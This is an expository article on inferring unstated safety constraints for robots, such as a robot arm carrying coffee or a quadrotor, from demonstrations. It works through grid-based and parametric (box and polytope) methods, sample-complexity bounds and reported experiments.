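# Learning unknown safety constraints from data in high-dimensional spaces

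## The problem and why the number of dimensions matters

Constraint learning uses recorded behaviour or labelled examples to infer limits that a system must respect but that nobody has written down. For example, a robot arm carrying a full cup of coffee to a person can safely swing the cup left or right. If the hand tilts too far, the coffee spills, and if the arm reaches too far forward, it gets closer to the person than they would like. Nobody has listed the permitted positions and angles, so the learner must infer them from recordings of motions in which the cup arrived full.

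Programming every such limit by hand is often impractical. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) adds that the limits usually hold across tasks: the coffee must stay in the cup wherever the cup starts and wherever it has to go. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older field, recovers a cost function from expert behaviour, and that function could include the spill limit as a penalty for tilting the cup. Chou and colleagues object that a learner cannot tell whether the demonstrator kept the cup level to avoid the penalty or because doing so lowered the rest of the path's cost, so a penalty fitted to one task may not carry over to a task with a different cost. They therefore take the cost as known and solve for the constraint.

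### Terms

A state is the list of numbers that describes a system at one instant. For this arm, those numbers are the angles of its seven joints. A trajectory is a sequence of states together with the controls (motor commands) that produced them. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and control. A cost is a number assigned to a trajectory, such as the distance the joints travel. A task consists of a start, a goal and a cost to keep low.

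The limit often applies to a quantity derived from the raw state. For example, whether coffee spills depends on the hand's pose (its position and orientation), and the seven joint angles matter only because they determine that pose. The constraint space is the space in which the limit is defined, here the space of poses, and each point in it is a constraint state. A known function maps each trajectory into this space. The safe set is the part of the space that the system may enter, and the learner has to find its complement, the unsafe set.

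A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that obeys every constraint, including the unknown one, and is optimal or nearly optimal for its task. Chou and colleagues call a trajectory nearly optimal if its cost is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable cost.

The system and the unknown constraint can have different numbers of dimensions. The arm has seven joints and its pose has six coordinates, so the two numbers are close. A quadrotor in the same paper has a twelve-dimensional state, but the unknown constraint involves only its three angular velocities. The dimension of the system affects how hard it is to find and simulate trajectories, which Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, call the most difficult part of their method. The dimension of the constraint space determines how large a space the learner has to divide into safe and unsafe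 regions, so a complicated machine with a three-dimensional constraint can be easier in that respect than a simple machine with a ten-dimensional one.

A parameterisation is a family of shapes described by a list of numbers, written θ. The learner assumes that the unsafe set belongs to this family. A known function g(k, θ) is positive when the constraint state k is safe under θ, and zero or negative when k is unsafe. For the arm, Chou and colleagues assume a lower and an upper limit on each of the three position coordinates and three angles, so the safe set is a six-dimensional box and θ consists of the twelve limits.

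A value of θ is consistent if it matches every safe and unsafe observation, and usually many values are consistent. A constraint state is guaranteed safe if every consistent value classifies it as safe, guaranteed unsafe if every consistent value classifies it as unsafe, and undecided otherwise. A method is conservative when its guaranteed safe states are all truly safe and its guaranteed unsafe states are all truly unsafe. If the observations are correct and the family contains the true shape, the true θ is consistent, so any classification shared by all consistent values is correct. This guarantee is no use if it applies to very few states. Coverage measures how much of the true safe or unsafe set a method has identified, often as intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume shared by the learned and true sets divided by the volume of their union.

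### Why safe data fit many unsafe sets

Learners work from three kinds of data. A safe demonstration is a trajectory whose states are all safe. An inferred violation is a trajectory that meets all the known constraints and has a lower cost than a demonstration, so at least one of its states must violate the unknown constraint, but the data don't show which. A labelled example is a single point marked safe or unsafe. Labelled examples are the most informative and can be the hardest to get. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) lists as an advantage of demonstrations that a person only has to confirm that a whole trajectory is safe, whereas several safe exploration methods need a label for each state.

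Suppose that only safe demonstrations are available, and that the recorded motions pass through 100 of the 400 cells in a two-dimensional constraint space. Each of the other 300 cells may be safe or unsafe, so 2³⁰⁰ different unsafe sets are consistent with the recordings. These range from the empty set, which lets the robot go anywhere, to the set of all 300 cells, which restricts it to cells already visited in a demonstration. More recordings shrink the largest possible unsafe set but never rule out the empty one.

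An inferred violation does rule it out, which is why so much of the field relies on some version of that step. For example, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) counts any altered plan with a higher reward than an optimal expert's as a violation. However, this still leaves uncertainty about which cells are unsafe. If a higher-reward trajectory passes through ten cells that no demonstration has visited, there are 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, ways to mark those cells so that at least one is unsafe.

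Learning theory has studied the safe-only case since the 1980s under the name of positive-only learning. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes it using the version space, which is the collection of all candidate sets that contain the observed points, and the closure, which is the intersection of those sets. The closure lies inside the true set because the true set is one of the sets being intersected. When the candidate sets are candidate safe sets, the closure is exactly the guaranteed safe region defined above.

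With no assumption about the safe set's shape, the closure of a few poses is just those poses. If the safe set is a box with sides parallel to the axes, the closure is the tightest box around the data, and a few recordings can certify a large volume. But even under this assumption, safe recordings alone can never show that a pose is unsafe, because for any pose outside the tightest box, some larger box contains both that pose and the data. According to *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026), a learner without unlabelled samples can control false positives (here, unsafe states that it calls safe) only through the structure of the class.

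Ben-David and colleagues recall the classical condition for learning from safe samples alone when the learner may output any set, including one outside the original family. Safe samples suffice if and only if the collection of all finite intersections of sets in the family has finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the sets in a collection can split into inside and outside in every possible way. Boxes meet this condition because an intersection of boxes is again a box (or empty).

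A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the plane, two numbers define it, an angle and an offset, while a box needs four. Yet Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) note in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that half-spaces cannot be learned from positive (here, safe) samples alone in two or more dimensions. If the safe samples fall at random on a circle that lies wholly on the safe side of the line, the intersection of all half-planes containing them is the polygon with the samples as its corners. That polygon contains no other point of the circle, so the next safe sample will almost surely fall outside it, however many samples came before. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that half-spaces become learnable if the learner can query the label of any point it chooses. Having few parameters is therefore not enough to make a family learnable from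 safe data alone; the intersections of its members must also belong to the family.

### Cells, parameters and samples

Without a parameterisation, the amount of data needed to learn a constraint grows quickly with dimension. A grid with 20 cells per axis has 20² = 400 cells in two dimensions and 20⁶ = 64 million in the six dimensions of a hand pose. Each cell is a separate unknown, and Chou and colleagues point out that on a grid a learner can guarantee as safe only the cells that demonstrations have visited. If each demonstration visited 100 cells and no two visited the same cell, covering the grid would take four demonstrations in two dimensions and 640,000 in six.

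Twelve numbers describe a six-dimensional box, so if the safe set is a box, each observation also gives information about poses far from the observed one. Suppose two safe poses lie ten cells apart along every axis. On a grid that treats each cell separately, we can certify only two cells from them. If the safe set is a box, we can certify the whole region with those poses at opposite corners, which reaches into 11⁶, or about 1.77 million, cells.

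A standard result turns this into a number of samples. The derivation below follows the University of Pennsylvania's *CIS 625 Problem Set 1* (2021), adapted to data that contain only safe points. Suppose the true safe set is an n-dimensional box R. The learner receives m safe points drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution over R and returns R′, the tightest box around them. Its error is the probability that a new safe point from the same distribution falls outside R′. The aim is an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

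1. The learned box R′ always lies inside R, so the only mistakes are safe states that the learner leaves out.
2. R has 2n faces. From each face, cut a strip inwards until it holds probability ε/2n. If at least one sample lands in every strip, R′ reaches into all of them, and whatever R′ misses lies within the strips. Their total probability is at most 2n × ε/2n = ε.
3. One sample misses a given strip with probability 1 − ε/2n. All m samples miss it with probability (1 − ε/2n)^m, because the draws are independent.
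4. The probability that the samples leave any of the 2n strips empty is at most the sum over the strips, 2n(1 − ε/2n)^m.
5. Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), that sum is at most 2n·e^(−εm/2n). Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

**m ≥ (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ).**

For a hand pose, n = 6. With ε = δ = 0.05, both 2n/ε and 2n/δ equal 240, and 240 × ln 240 ≈ 1,315.4, so 1,316 samples are enough. The formula does not depend on the distribution, the size of the box, or any choice of resolution.

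| Dimensions of the constraint space | Grid cells at 20 per axis | Numbers that fix a box | Samples sufficient for the box (ε = δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 4 | 351 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 6 | 575 |
| 6 | 64,000,000 | 12 | 1,316 |
| 12 | about 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 24 | 2,964 |

Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of cells, while the sample bound slightly more than doubles.

The 1,316 examples are sufficient but not necessary. In *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, Auer and Ortner prove a tighter bound, (e/ε)(d + ln(1/δ)), where e is the base of natural logarithms and d is the VC dimension. The bound applies to regions with flat faces whose directions are fixed in advance, such as boxes. For the six-dimensional box, d = 12 and the bound is about 816 examples. They also observe that the rule "return the smallest consistent set" does not use negative examples,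 so labelled spills would not change the tightest box.

The error ε measures the permitted space that a planner confined to R′ gives up. The planner enters no forbidden poses, but this guarantee depends on step 1, which holds only if the true safe set is a box. If a lamp stands in one corner of the region that the demonstrations span, the tightest box around the safe poses can include the lamp, and no amount of safe data will reveal the mistake.

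### When the shape is only convex

A natural alternative is to assume only that the safe set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. All boxes, balls and half-spaces are convex. The smallest convex set that contains the safe samples is their convex hull, the shape a sheet of rubber would take if stretched tightly around them. In high dimensions, convexity still leaves an enormous number of candidate sets.

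In *Learning convex bodies is hard*, Goyal and Rademacher (2009) prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed to learn an unknown convex body in d dimensions. The learner may draw uniformly random points from the body and ask whether any point it chooses lies inside. For any error ε between 8/d and 1/8, there is a distribution over convex bodies for which any learner that succeeds with probability above one half needs at least 2^Ω(√(d/ε)) draws and questions in total. The Ω means that the exponent is at least a constant multiple of √(d/ε), so the theorem describes how the requirement grows but doesn't give a count for a particular d.

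The proof constructs convex bodies that differ only where samples rarely land. It starts with the r-dimensional version of an octahedron, which has 2^r faces, and adds a very low pyramid to any selection of those faces. The pyramids' height is chosen so that every selection gives a convex body. The learner gets information about a pyramid only from random points that fall inside it. All 2^r possible pyramids together have just 1/(r − 1) of the octahedron's volume, so a number of samples polynomial in r leaves almost every face unexamined.

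Two of these bodies may differ by a single pyramid, so a learner could mistake one for the other with very little error. Goyal and Rademacher therefore use an error-correcting code to pick out a subfamily in which any two bodies disagree on at least a quarter of the faces. They then take products of k such bodies, in d = kr dimensions, and choose the products so that any two barely overlap. A learner that approximates one of these products has therefore identified it. The family has more than 2^(ck2^r) members for some constant c, and each draw or question has a limited number of possible answers. A counting argument then shows that the learner needs on the order of 2^r/r draws or questions. The permitted error limits r to order √(d/ε), and taking r that large gives the bound.

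The conditions on ε can hold together only when d exceeds 64, so the theorem does not prove that convex hulls fail for the six-dimensional pose of a hand. It does show that in high dimensions a learner that relies on convexity alone can need exponentially many samples. Labels do not remove this difficulty, because the bound holds even when the learner can ask about any point. Goyal and Rademacher report that polynomially many random samples are enough for a convex body with flat faces if the number of faces is polynomial in d, but they leave open whether any algorithm could learn the body in polynomial time. Fewer samples are enough because such a body has a short description, and a box, with 2d faces, is only the most convenient example.

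### Demonstrations are not random samples

The bound for boxes requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, but a demonstration does not provide such draws, because consecutive states of a moving arm lie close together. A recording with 1,316 time steps may run through the middle of the safe set and touch none of the twelve strips. It would then determine the limits much less accurately than 1,316 independent poses would.

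The dependence can also help the learner. A demonstrator who minimises a cost function tends to move right up to the limit that blocks a better path, so one well-placed motion can locate a face that random samples would approach only slowly. Researchers also choose tasks that will be informative. Chou and colleagues fitted their six-dimensional pose box for the arm with seven such demonstrations, using inferred violations as evidence of what was unsafe. The sample bound explains why twelve unknown numbers are manageable and 64 million are not, but it does not predict how many demonstrations the methods below will need.

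## Inferring unsafe behaviour from safe demonstrations: the 2018 grid method

In 2018 Chou and colleagues published a method that infers thousands of unsafe trajectories from a handful of safe demonstrations. It divides the constraint space into cells and uses both the safe and unsafe trajectories to work out which cells are unsafe. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the unsafe set, but the learner must know a lot about the demonstrator's task.

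### Why a cheaper trajectory must be unsafe

The demonstrator looks for the lowest-cost trajectory that meets the constraints given to the learner and keeps every state out of the unsafe set A, which is unknown to the learner. The known constraints are the dynamics, the control limits, the start and the goal. Let ξ* be an optimal demonstration, and let ξ be any trajectory that meets the known constraints and has a lower cost than ξ*.

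1. Suppose that ξ stays out of A at every time step.
2. Then ξ meets all the constraints, so the demonstrator could have used it.
3. But ξ is cheaper than ξ*, which contradicts the assumption that ξ* is optimal.
4. Therefore ξ enters A at one or more time steps.

For example, suppose a robot moves in a plane from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in two steps, and its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. The straight route through (1, 0) costs 1 + 1 = 2. The demonstrator goes through (1, 1) instead, which costs 2 + 2 = 4. A route through the midpoint (a, b) costs 2 + 2[(a − 1)² + b²], so it is cheaper than the demonstration exactly when (a, b) lies inside the circle of radius 1 around (1, 0). The start and goal are safe, so the midpoint is the only state that can break the rule. Every point inside the circle must be unsafe, and the learner has found this out from one safe recording. (Time is discrete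 here, so only the recorded points have to be safe, and the line between them may cross A.)

The argument fails if the learner has the wrong cost function. If the demonstrator went through (1, 1) for a reason the cost function omits, such as a better view, the points inside the circle may all be safe. The argument also fails if the learner leaves out a known constraint, because a lower-cost route that the motors can't follow is no evidence about A. The 2018 method uses explicit equations for the dynamics. Chou and colleagues relax this requirement in their 2019 work on parametric constraints, where the learner can instead feed a sequence of controls into a simulator and check the resulting trajectory.

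The demonstrations must also be globally optimal. If someone drives around the left side of a building, unaware of a shorter safe route on the right, the learner would wrongly infer that the route on the right is unsafe, even if the driver found the best route on the left. Chou and colleagues acknowledge in the longer journal version that they have no guarantee for demonstrations that are only locally optimal.

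The method can, however, handle a demonstration whose cost is at most 1 + δ times the optimum. If such a demonstration costs c, the optimum costs at least c/(1 + δ), so any trajectory that meets the known constraints and costs less than this threshold must be unsafe. In the two-step example, δ = 0.25 lowers the threshold from 4 to 3.2 and shrinks the circle's radius from 1 to about 0.77. With δ = 1 the threshold is 2, which is the cost of the straight route, so no lower-cost trajectory exists and the learner can infer nothing.

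The learner can also keep the trajectories whose costs lie between c/(1 + δ) and c, and give each one a probability of being unsafe. This uses more of the data, but the results depend on how well those probabilities describe the demonstrator.

### Sampling the cheaper trajectories

Finding cheaper trajectories is harder than finding midpoints in the example suggests. A whole trajectory is a point in a space whose coordinates are all of its states and controls. For a robot with two position coordinates and two controls, a trajectory of 25 states has 98 coordinates. Chou and colleagues explore this space with hit-and-run sampling, an existing method for drawing random points from a set:

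1. Start at the demonstration.
2. Choose a direction at random.
3. Draw a line through the current point in that direction, and find the part of it that lies in the set of cheaper trajectories meeting the known constraints.
4. Pick a point uniformly at random on that part, and record it as an inferred violation.
5. Repeat from the new point.

In the two-step example, the sampler starts at the midpoint (1, 1). If the first direction is vertical, the line crosses the circle from (1, 1) to (1, −1), and the sampler might pick (1, 0.6). If the next direction is horizontal, the line runs inside the circle from (0.2, 0.6) to (1.8, 0.6), and the sampler picks a point on that segment. As the number of steps grows, the samples approach a uniform distribution over the disc.

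Step 3 is easiest when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. The lower-cost trajectories then form an ellipsoid, and solving a quadratic equation gives the two ends of the line. For other convex costs, Chou and colleagues find the ends numerically. In the remaining cases, the line may pass in and out of the set several times, so the sampler tries a random step length. If the result falls outside the set, it narrows the range of step lengths and tries again. This version still approaches a uniform distribution but needs more samples.

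Sampling is slowest when the dynamics allow little freedom of motion, because the set of trajectories with lower objective values is then thin. Chou and colleagues note that the sampler may have to take very small steps in this case, which leaves its samples close together.

### Why short segments are more informative

A long trajectory with a lower cost than the demonstration is weak evidence, because it does not show which of its states are unsafe. Suppose it passes through T different cells of a grid with G cells, and its first and last cells are safe. It rules out only the unsafe sets that leave all T − 2 cells in between safe, which are at most 2^(G−T+2) of the 2^G candidates. With ten cells in between, it rules out at most one candidate in 1,024.

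Suppose the sampler moves only one point of the demonstration. If this lowers the trajectory's objective value, the new point must be unsafe, because the demonstration has shown that all the others are safe. This rules out every candidate unsafe set that does not include the new point's cell, which can be up to half of the candidates.

The sampler therefore works on short segments of each demonstration. If the cost is a sum over time steps, as path length is, lowering the cost of a segment always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory, so the sampler can ignore the rest of the demonstration. For other costs, lowering the cost of a segment might raise the total, so the sampler has to check the cost of the whole trajectory.

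### The integer program

The learner gives each cell zᵢ a variable O(zᵢ), which equals 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. It then looks for values that meet two conditions:

- For each demonstration, the sum of O(zᵢ) over the cells it visits is **0**.
- For each cheaper trajectory, the sum of O(zᵢ) over the cells it visits is **at least 1**.

Suppose a lower-cost trajectory visits cells 3, 4 and 5, and demonstrations have visited cells 3 and 4. The first condition makes O(z₃) and O(z₄) zero, so the second requires O(z₅) to be 1. If no demonstration had visited cell 4, the program could mark cell 4, cell 5 or both as unsafe.

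Many assignments usually satisfy the conditions, and listing them all could take as long as searching every possible grid. Chou and colleagues instead find the guaranteed unsafe cells by testing each unvisited cell separately. They force the cell to be safe and use a solver to check whether any assignment still satisfies the conditions. If none does, the cell is unsafe in every consistent assignment.

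If we assume that one unvisited cell is safe and all the others are unsafe, the second condition can fail only for a lower-cost trajectory whose sole unvisited cell is the one we assumed safe. A cell is therefore guaranteed unsafe only if some lower-cost trajectory passes through it and otherwise stays in visited cells, so we can use each lower-cost trajectory to identify at most one cell as unsafe.

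To also produce a single best guess for the whole grid, Chou and colleagues add a preference for smooth maps, in which neighbouring cells tend to have the same label. One version of the program gives each cell a 0 or a 1, and another gives it a value between 0 and 1, which they interpret as a probability. The second version can also use trajectories that are only probably unsafe. Neither version is guaranteed to be conservative, because the true map may not be smooth.

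### The boundary shell

Even with unlimited demonstrations, the learner can certify only a layer near the boundary of the unsafe set A. This layer, the shell, is the part of A within Δx of its boundary, where Δx is the greatest distance the system can move in one time step. Consider a violating trajectory whose start and goal are safe. The state just before its first unsafe state is safe and at most Δx away from it. The line between those two states crosses the boundary, so the first unsafe state lies in the shell.

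Every inferred violation therefore has at least one state in the shell. An unsafe set consisting of the shell alone, with everything deeper inside marked safe, would agree with all the demonstrations and account for all the violations, so no data of this kind can distinguish it from the true set. The learner can never guarantee that a state deeper than Δx is unsafe unless it assumes more about the set's shape.

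In continuous time a system can't jump over the boundary, so the shell shrinks to the boundary. In discrete time, the method may still be unable to learn parts of the shell. If only one sequence of controls takes the system from its start to its goal, there is no alternative trajectory to compare with the demonstration. When the cost is path length, a straight segment provides no examples of constraint violations either, because no shorter path connects its ends.

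The method can also certify safe states as unsafe if the grid is too coarse. Chou and colleagues prove that, in discrete time, every certified cell is unsafe when no cell contains both safe and unsafe states. If some cells contain both, the certified region may extend beyond the unsafe set A by up to R*, the radius of the smallest ball large enough to contain any single cell.

For a continuous trajectory, the learner must also record at least one point in every cell the trajectory enters. Otherwise the unsafe part might fall between two recorded points, and the program would mark some other cell unsafe to account for the violation. The error can then be as large as R* plus the greatest distance between two points on the same sampled segment. If a later demonstration visits a wrongly marked cell, the program drops the trajectory that caused the mistake.

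### Experiments

Chou and colleagues first measured how much information the violations add to safe data. In a 5 × 5 grid world with a U-shaped unsafe set, an agent that could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells took the shortest safe path between a start and a goal. The grid is small enough to list every shorter trajectory and count how many of the 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) possible unsafe sets remain consistent with the data.

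| Demonstrations | Consistent sets, safe data only | Consistent sets, with violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The figure of 256 is 2⁸, so four demonstrations left eight cells unvisited. The violations showed whether six of these were safe. At least one of the other two must be unsafe, which leaves three possibilities. No further demonstration could distinguish them, because no task has a lower-cost path through just one of the two cells.

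The other experiments used larger grids and moving vehicles. Three of them used a standard simplified car model, in which the car drives forwards at constant speed and can turn only at a limited rate. All the computations ran on a 2017 laptop.

| System | State dimensions | Constraint dimensions | Demonstrations | Trajectories sampled | Sampling time | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
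| Point robot, U-shaped obstacle | 2 | 2 | 11 | 300,000 | 11.5 min | 3 min |
| Point robot with momentum, two obstacles | 4 | 2 | 5 | 150,000 | 4.5 min | 4.5 min |
| Car, one obstacle | 3 | 2 | 15 | 10,000 | 2 h | 4 min |
| Car steered by humans | 3 | 2 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 h | 2 min |
| Car on hilly ground | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 30 min | 4 min |

For the U-shaped obstacle, the 0-or-1 program with the smoothness preference recovered the unsafe set with zero error. The guaranteed unsafe cells covered much less of it, missing the parts along long straight edges, where no path with a lower objective value has only one state inside the obstacle. The zero-error result therefore depended on the smoothness preference, which happened to suit this obstacle.

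The error was also nearly zero for the car with one obstacle, but the program certified a few safe cells as unsafe. Chou and colleagues calculate that the certified region could in theory extend 8.2 units beyond the obstacle. Their plots show an area only 8 units across, so the guarantee is almost useless here, although the actual mistakes were small.

In the experiment with human drivers, who had to steer around a box and between trees in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated any trajectory whose cost was below 0.9 times the demonstration's as certainly unsafe. Between 0.9 and 1 times that cost, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell linearly from 1 to 0. This experiment had the largest error of the five, which they expected because some of the labels would be wrong.

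On the hilly ground, the car slips where the slope reaches 0.05. Chou and colleagues defined the constraint on the slope instead of the car's position, which reduced the constraint space to one dimension. They divided slopes from 0 to 0.15 into steps of 0.005, and a single demonstration was enough to recover the limit exactly. A good choice of constraint space can make the constraint much easier to learn, but someone has to know beforehand that slope is the quantity that matters.

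The journal version adds a comparison with inverse reinforcement learning on a small grid, where an agent walks around a wall of unsafe cells to reach a goal. Chou and colleagues construct penalties that make the single demonstration optimal, as that approach requires. But when the agent starts from a different corner, the best path under those penalties goes through the wall, because the shorter distance outweighs the penalty. From the same demonstration, the grid method certifies every cell of the wall as unsafe, and a planner that avoids those cells finds a safe path from the new start. The example proves only that penalties fitted to one task can fail on another. Different penalties, large enough to keep the agent out of the wall from every start, would have fitted the demonstration equally well.

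### Why the method scales exponentially

None of these experiments has a constraint space of more than two dimensions. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the program needs a variable for every cell and may need to run the solver once for every unvisited cell.

The amount of data needed also grows with dimension, so a faster solver would not remove the problem. For example, if a cube-shaped unsafe set is 10 cells wide and the system moves at most one cell width per step, only the outer layer of cells is learnable. That layer has 10² − 8² = 36 cells in two dimensions and 10⁶ − 8⁶ = 737,856 in six. Each of those cells needs its own lower-cost trajectory, so even the 300,000 trajectories that Chou and colleagues sampled for the U-shaped obstacle could certify fewer than half of them. The demonstrations would also have to visit all the other cells on each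 of those trajectories.

Chou and colleagues call the grid the largest shortcoming of their method, and they propose a grid-free version for convex unsafe sets.

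## A known shape: learning box constraints for a robot arm and a quadrotor

In 2019, Chou and colleagues replaced the grid with a shape defined by a few numbers. As in the 2018 method, hit-and-run sampling first produces trajectories that do better than a demonstration on the task objective and so must break the unknown constraint. The solver then searches for the shape's numbers instead of a label for every cell.

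### One unknown number

Suppose a constraint state is a single number k, such as the tilt of the hand holding the cup, and every state up to an unknown limit t is safe. The demonstrations reach 0.50, so t is at least 0.50. A lower-cost trajectory visits 0.40, 0.55 and 0.62, so at least one of these states is above t. The largest must therefore be above t, so t is less than 0.62.

Every consistent t classifies states up to 0.50 as safe and states at or above 0.62 as unsafe. States in between are undecided. For example, 0.55 is safe if t = 0.60 and unsafe if t = 0.52.

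If 0.55 and 0.62 fell in different cells of a grid, the same trajectory would not certify either cell as unsafe. With a threshold, the learner can certify that a tilt of 0.90 is unsafe even though no trajectory reached it. More data helps only if it narrows the range of possible values for t. A second lower-cost trajectory that peaks at 0.53 would leave t between 0.50 and 0.53, but a thousand that peak at 0.70 would not narrow the range at all.

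For a general shape, the learner looks for a parameter value θ that meets two conditions:

- g(k, θ) > 0 for **every** constraint state k on each demonstration.
- g(k, θ) ≤ 0 for **at least one** constraint state k on each lower-cost trajectory.

This is the parametric feasibility problem, and its solutions are the consistent values of θ. In the example, θ is the single number t and g(k, t) is t − k. (Strictly, this g counts the limit itself as unsafe, which makes no practical difference.)

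### Why a second coordinate needs either-or variables

With one coordinate, "at least one of these states is unsafe" reduces to a single inequality about the largest state. With two coordinates it doesn't. Suppose the hand has a tilt limit t₁ and a limit t₂ on how far it reaches forward, and a state is safe if it respects both. The demonstrations reach 0.50 in tilt and 0.30 in reach. A lower-cost trajectory visits three states, written as (tilt, reach):

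- **(0.40, 0.20)** is safe, because both numbers are within the demonstrated range.
- **(0.62, 0.25)** can be unsafe only because of its tilt.
- **(0.45, 0.48)** can be unsafe only because of its reach.

So t₁ is less than 0.62, t₂ is less than 0.48, or both. The values (0.55, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.35) for (t₁, t₂) are consistent, but their midpoint, (0.725, 0.625), is not. If two points satisfy a list of linear inequalities, their midpoint does too, so no such list can describe the consistent pairs.

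The standard remedy is to add a switch for each alternative. Let b₁ and b₂ be variables that can only be 0 or 1, and let M be a large number:

- t₁ < 0.62 + M(1 − b₁)
- t₂ < 0.48 + M(1 − b₂)
- b₁ + b₂ ≥ 1

If b₁ = 1, the first line becomes t₁ < 0.62. If b₁ = 0, it becomes t₁ < 0.62 + M, which has no effect when M is large enough. The third line requires at least one switch to be on, and the solver determines which. This is the big-M formulation, and it produces a mixed-integer program because the switches must be whole numbers while the limits can take any value.

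If M is too small, the method can certify safe states as unsafe. Suppose the true limits are t₁ = 1.3 and t₂ = 0.4. With M = 0.5, the first line requires t₁ < 1.12 even when its switch is off, so the program excludes the true limits. The learner would then wrongly certify a tilt of 1.2 as unsafe.

### Shapes with flat faces

The same technique works for any polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. A polytope consists of the points k that satisfy Hk ≤ h, where each row of the matrix H and the vector h describes one face. A box in n dimensions has 2n rows, one for each upper and lower limit. Chou and colleagues also allow the entries of H to be unknown, so the learner can find the directions of the faces as well as their positions. The program stays linear because the unknown entries of H are multiplied only by the states k, which are known from the data.

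The number of switches depends on whether the polytope is the unsafe set or the safe set. If it is the unsafe set, each demonstration state must lie beyond at least one face, which requires one switch per face. Each lower-cost trajectory must also have at least one state inside all the faces, which requires one switch per state.

If the polytope is the safe set, as it is for the arm and the quadrotor, every demonstration state must lie on the inner side of every face. Encoding this requires no switches. Each lower-cost trajectory must have at least one state beyond at least one face, which requires a switch for every pair of state and face.

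Chou and colleagues prove that the big-M program has the same solutions as the original problem when M is larger than a bound that depends on the data and the permitted range of θ. For demonstration states, the bound in their theorem has the wrong sign. The theorem requires M to exceed the largest entry of Hk − h, but the proof requires M to exceed the largest entry of h − Hk.

Unions of polytopes lead to similar programs. For shapes built from curved convex sets, the paper instead suggests a solver that combines true-or-false logic with convex optimisation.

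### Slack variables for imperfect data

Imperfect demonstrations can make the conditions contradict each other. Suppose a human demonstrator takes an inefficient route, and the sampler finds a more efficient trajectory that peaks at a tilt of 0.45. The learner treats that trajectory as a violation, but the demonstrations reached 0.50 safely, so no value of t satisfies both conditions.

To handle this, Chou and colleagues give each lower-cost trajectory a slack variable v that is either 0 or 1. The program requires a trajectory to contain at least one unsafe state only if v = 1, and the solver minimises the number of trajectories with v = 0. It therefore finds a shape that accounts for as many of the supposed violations as possible.

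This only deals with mistakes that contradict other data. Suppose the true limit is 0.60, and a safe trajectory that peaks at 0.52 is mislabeled as a violation. A limit of 0.51 fits all the data, so the solver does not discard the trajectory, and the learner wrongly certifies the states from 0.52 to 0.60 as unsafe.

### Testing a state by forcing the opposite label

As on the grid, the learner checks whether a state must be safe or unsafe by assuming the opposite and seeing whether any solution remains. When the constraint's shape is known, the learner can use this test to certify unvisited states as safe as well as unsafe.

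In the one-number example, the test works as follows:

| State | Forced label | Condition added | Does any t from 0.50 up to 0.62 fit? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | safe | t ≥ 0.70 | no | guaranteed unsafe |
| 0.30 | unsafe | t < 0.30 | no | guaranteed safe |
| 0.55 | safe | t ≥ 0.55 | yes | not guaranteed unsafe |
| 0.55 | unsafe | t < 0.55 | yes | not guaranteed safe |

The test can also certify states when the learner doesn't know which limit the demonstrator was respecting. In the two-coordinate example, (0.70, 0.60) can be safe only if t₁ ≥ 0.70 and t₂ ≥ 0.60. That contradicts both alternatives, so the state is guaranteed unsafe. The same is true of every state with a tilt of at least 0.62 and a reach of at least 0.48. The state (0.70, 0.20) remains undecided, because the lower-cost trajectory could have broken the reach limit instead of the tilt limit.

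### From single states to volumes

A planner needs whole regions, and a continuous space has too many points to test one at a time. Chou and colleagues pick a query point that is guaranteed unsafe and use the solver to find the smallest cube around it containing a state that some consistent θ classifies as safe. Any smaller cube around the same point is guaranteed unsafe throughout. For the query (0.80, 0.60), the nearest edge of the certified region is at a reach of 0.48, so one run certifies a square that extends almost 0.12 in each direction. The learner repeats this from other query points and combines the cubes. A similar program extracts guaranteed safe volumes.

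If the unsafe set is a box, the learner can use a faster method. The guaranteed unsafe region is the intersection of all the consistent boxes, which is also a box. The learner can therefore start at one guaranteed unsafe state and find each face of the region by binary search. Each step runs the solver once to test the midpoint of the remaining range, then discards half of that range. Twelve steps reduce a range of 3 units to less than 0.001, so 144 runs locate all twelve faces of a six-dimensional box. At two seconds a run, that takes about five minutes.

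The guaranteed safe region is everything outside the union of the consistent boxes. It is harder to describe because that union is usually not a box. Chou and colleagues replace the union with the smallest box that contains it and certify only what lies outside that box. This is still conservative, but it can discard much of the guaranteed safe region.

When the safe set is the box, the approximation affects the guaranteed unsafe region instead. In the two-coordinate example, some consistent boxes extend arbitrarily far in tilt and others arbitrarily far in reach. The smallest box around all of them covers the whole space, so the fast method would certify no unsafe states, although the slower test certifies a whole corner. The learner can avoid this loss by using lower-cost trajectories that differ from a demonstration at a single state and exceed the demonstrated range in only one coordinate,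 because each such trajectory limits one face of the box by itself.

### Why the certified states are correct

Chou and colleagues prove that the method is conservative for a discrete-time system whose unsafe set belongs to the assumed family. The proof uses the point from the first section that the true θ is consistent with the data and so agrees with every guaranteed label. The true θ is consistent because every demonstration obeys the true constraint and every lower-cost trajectory violates it.

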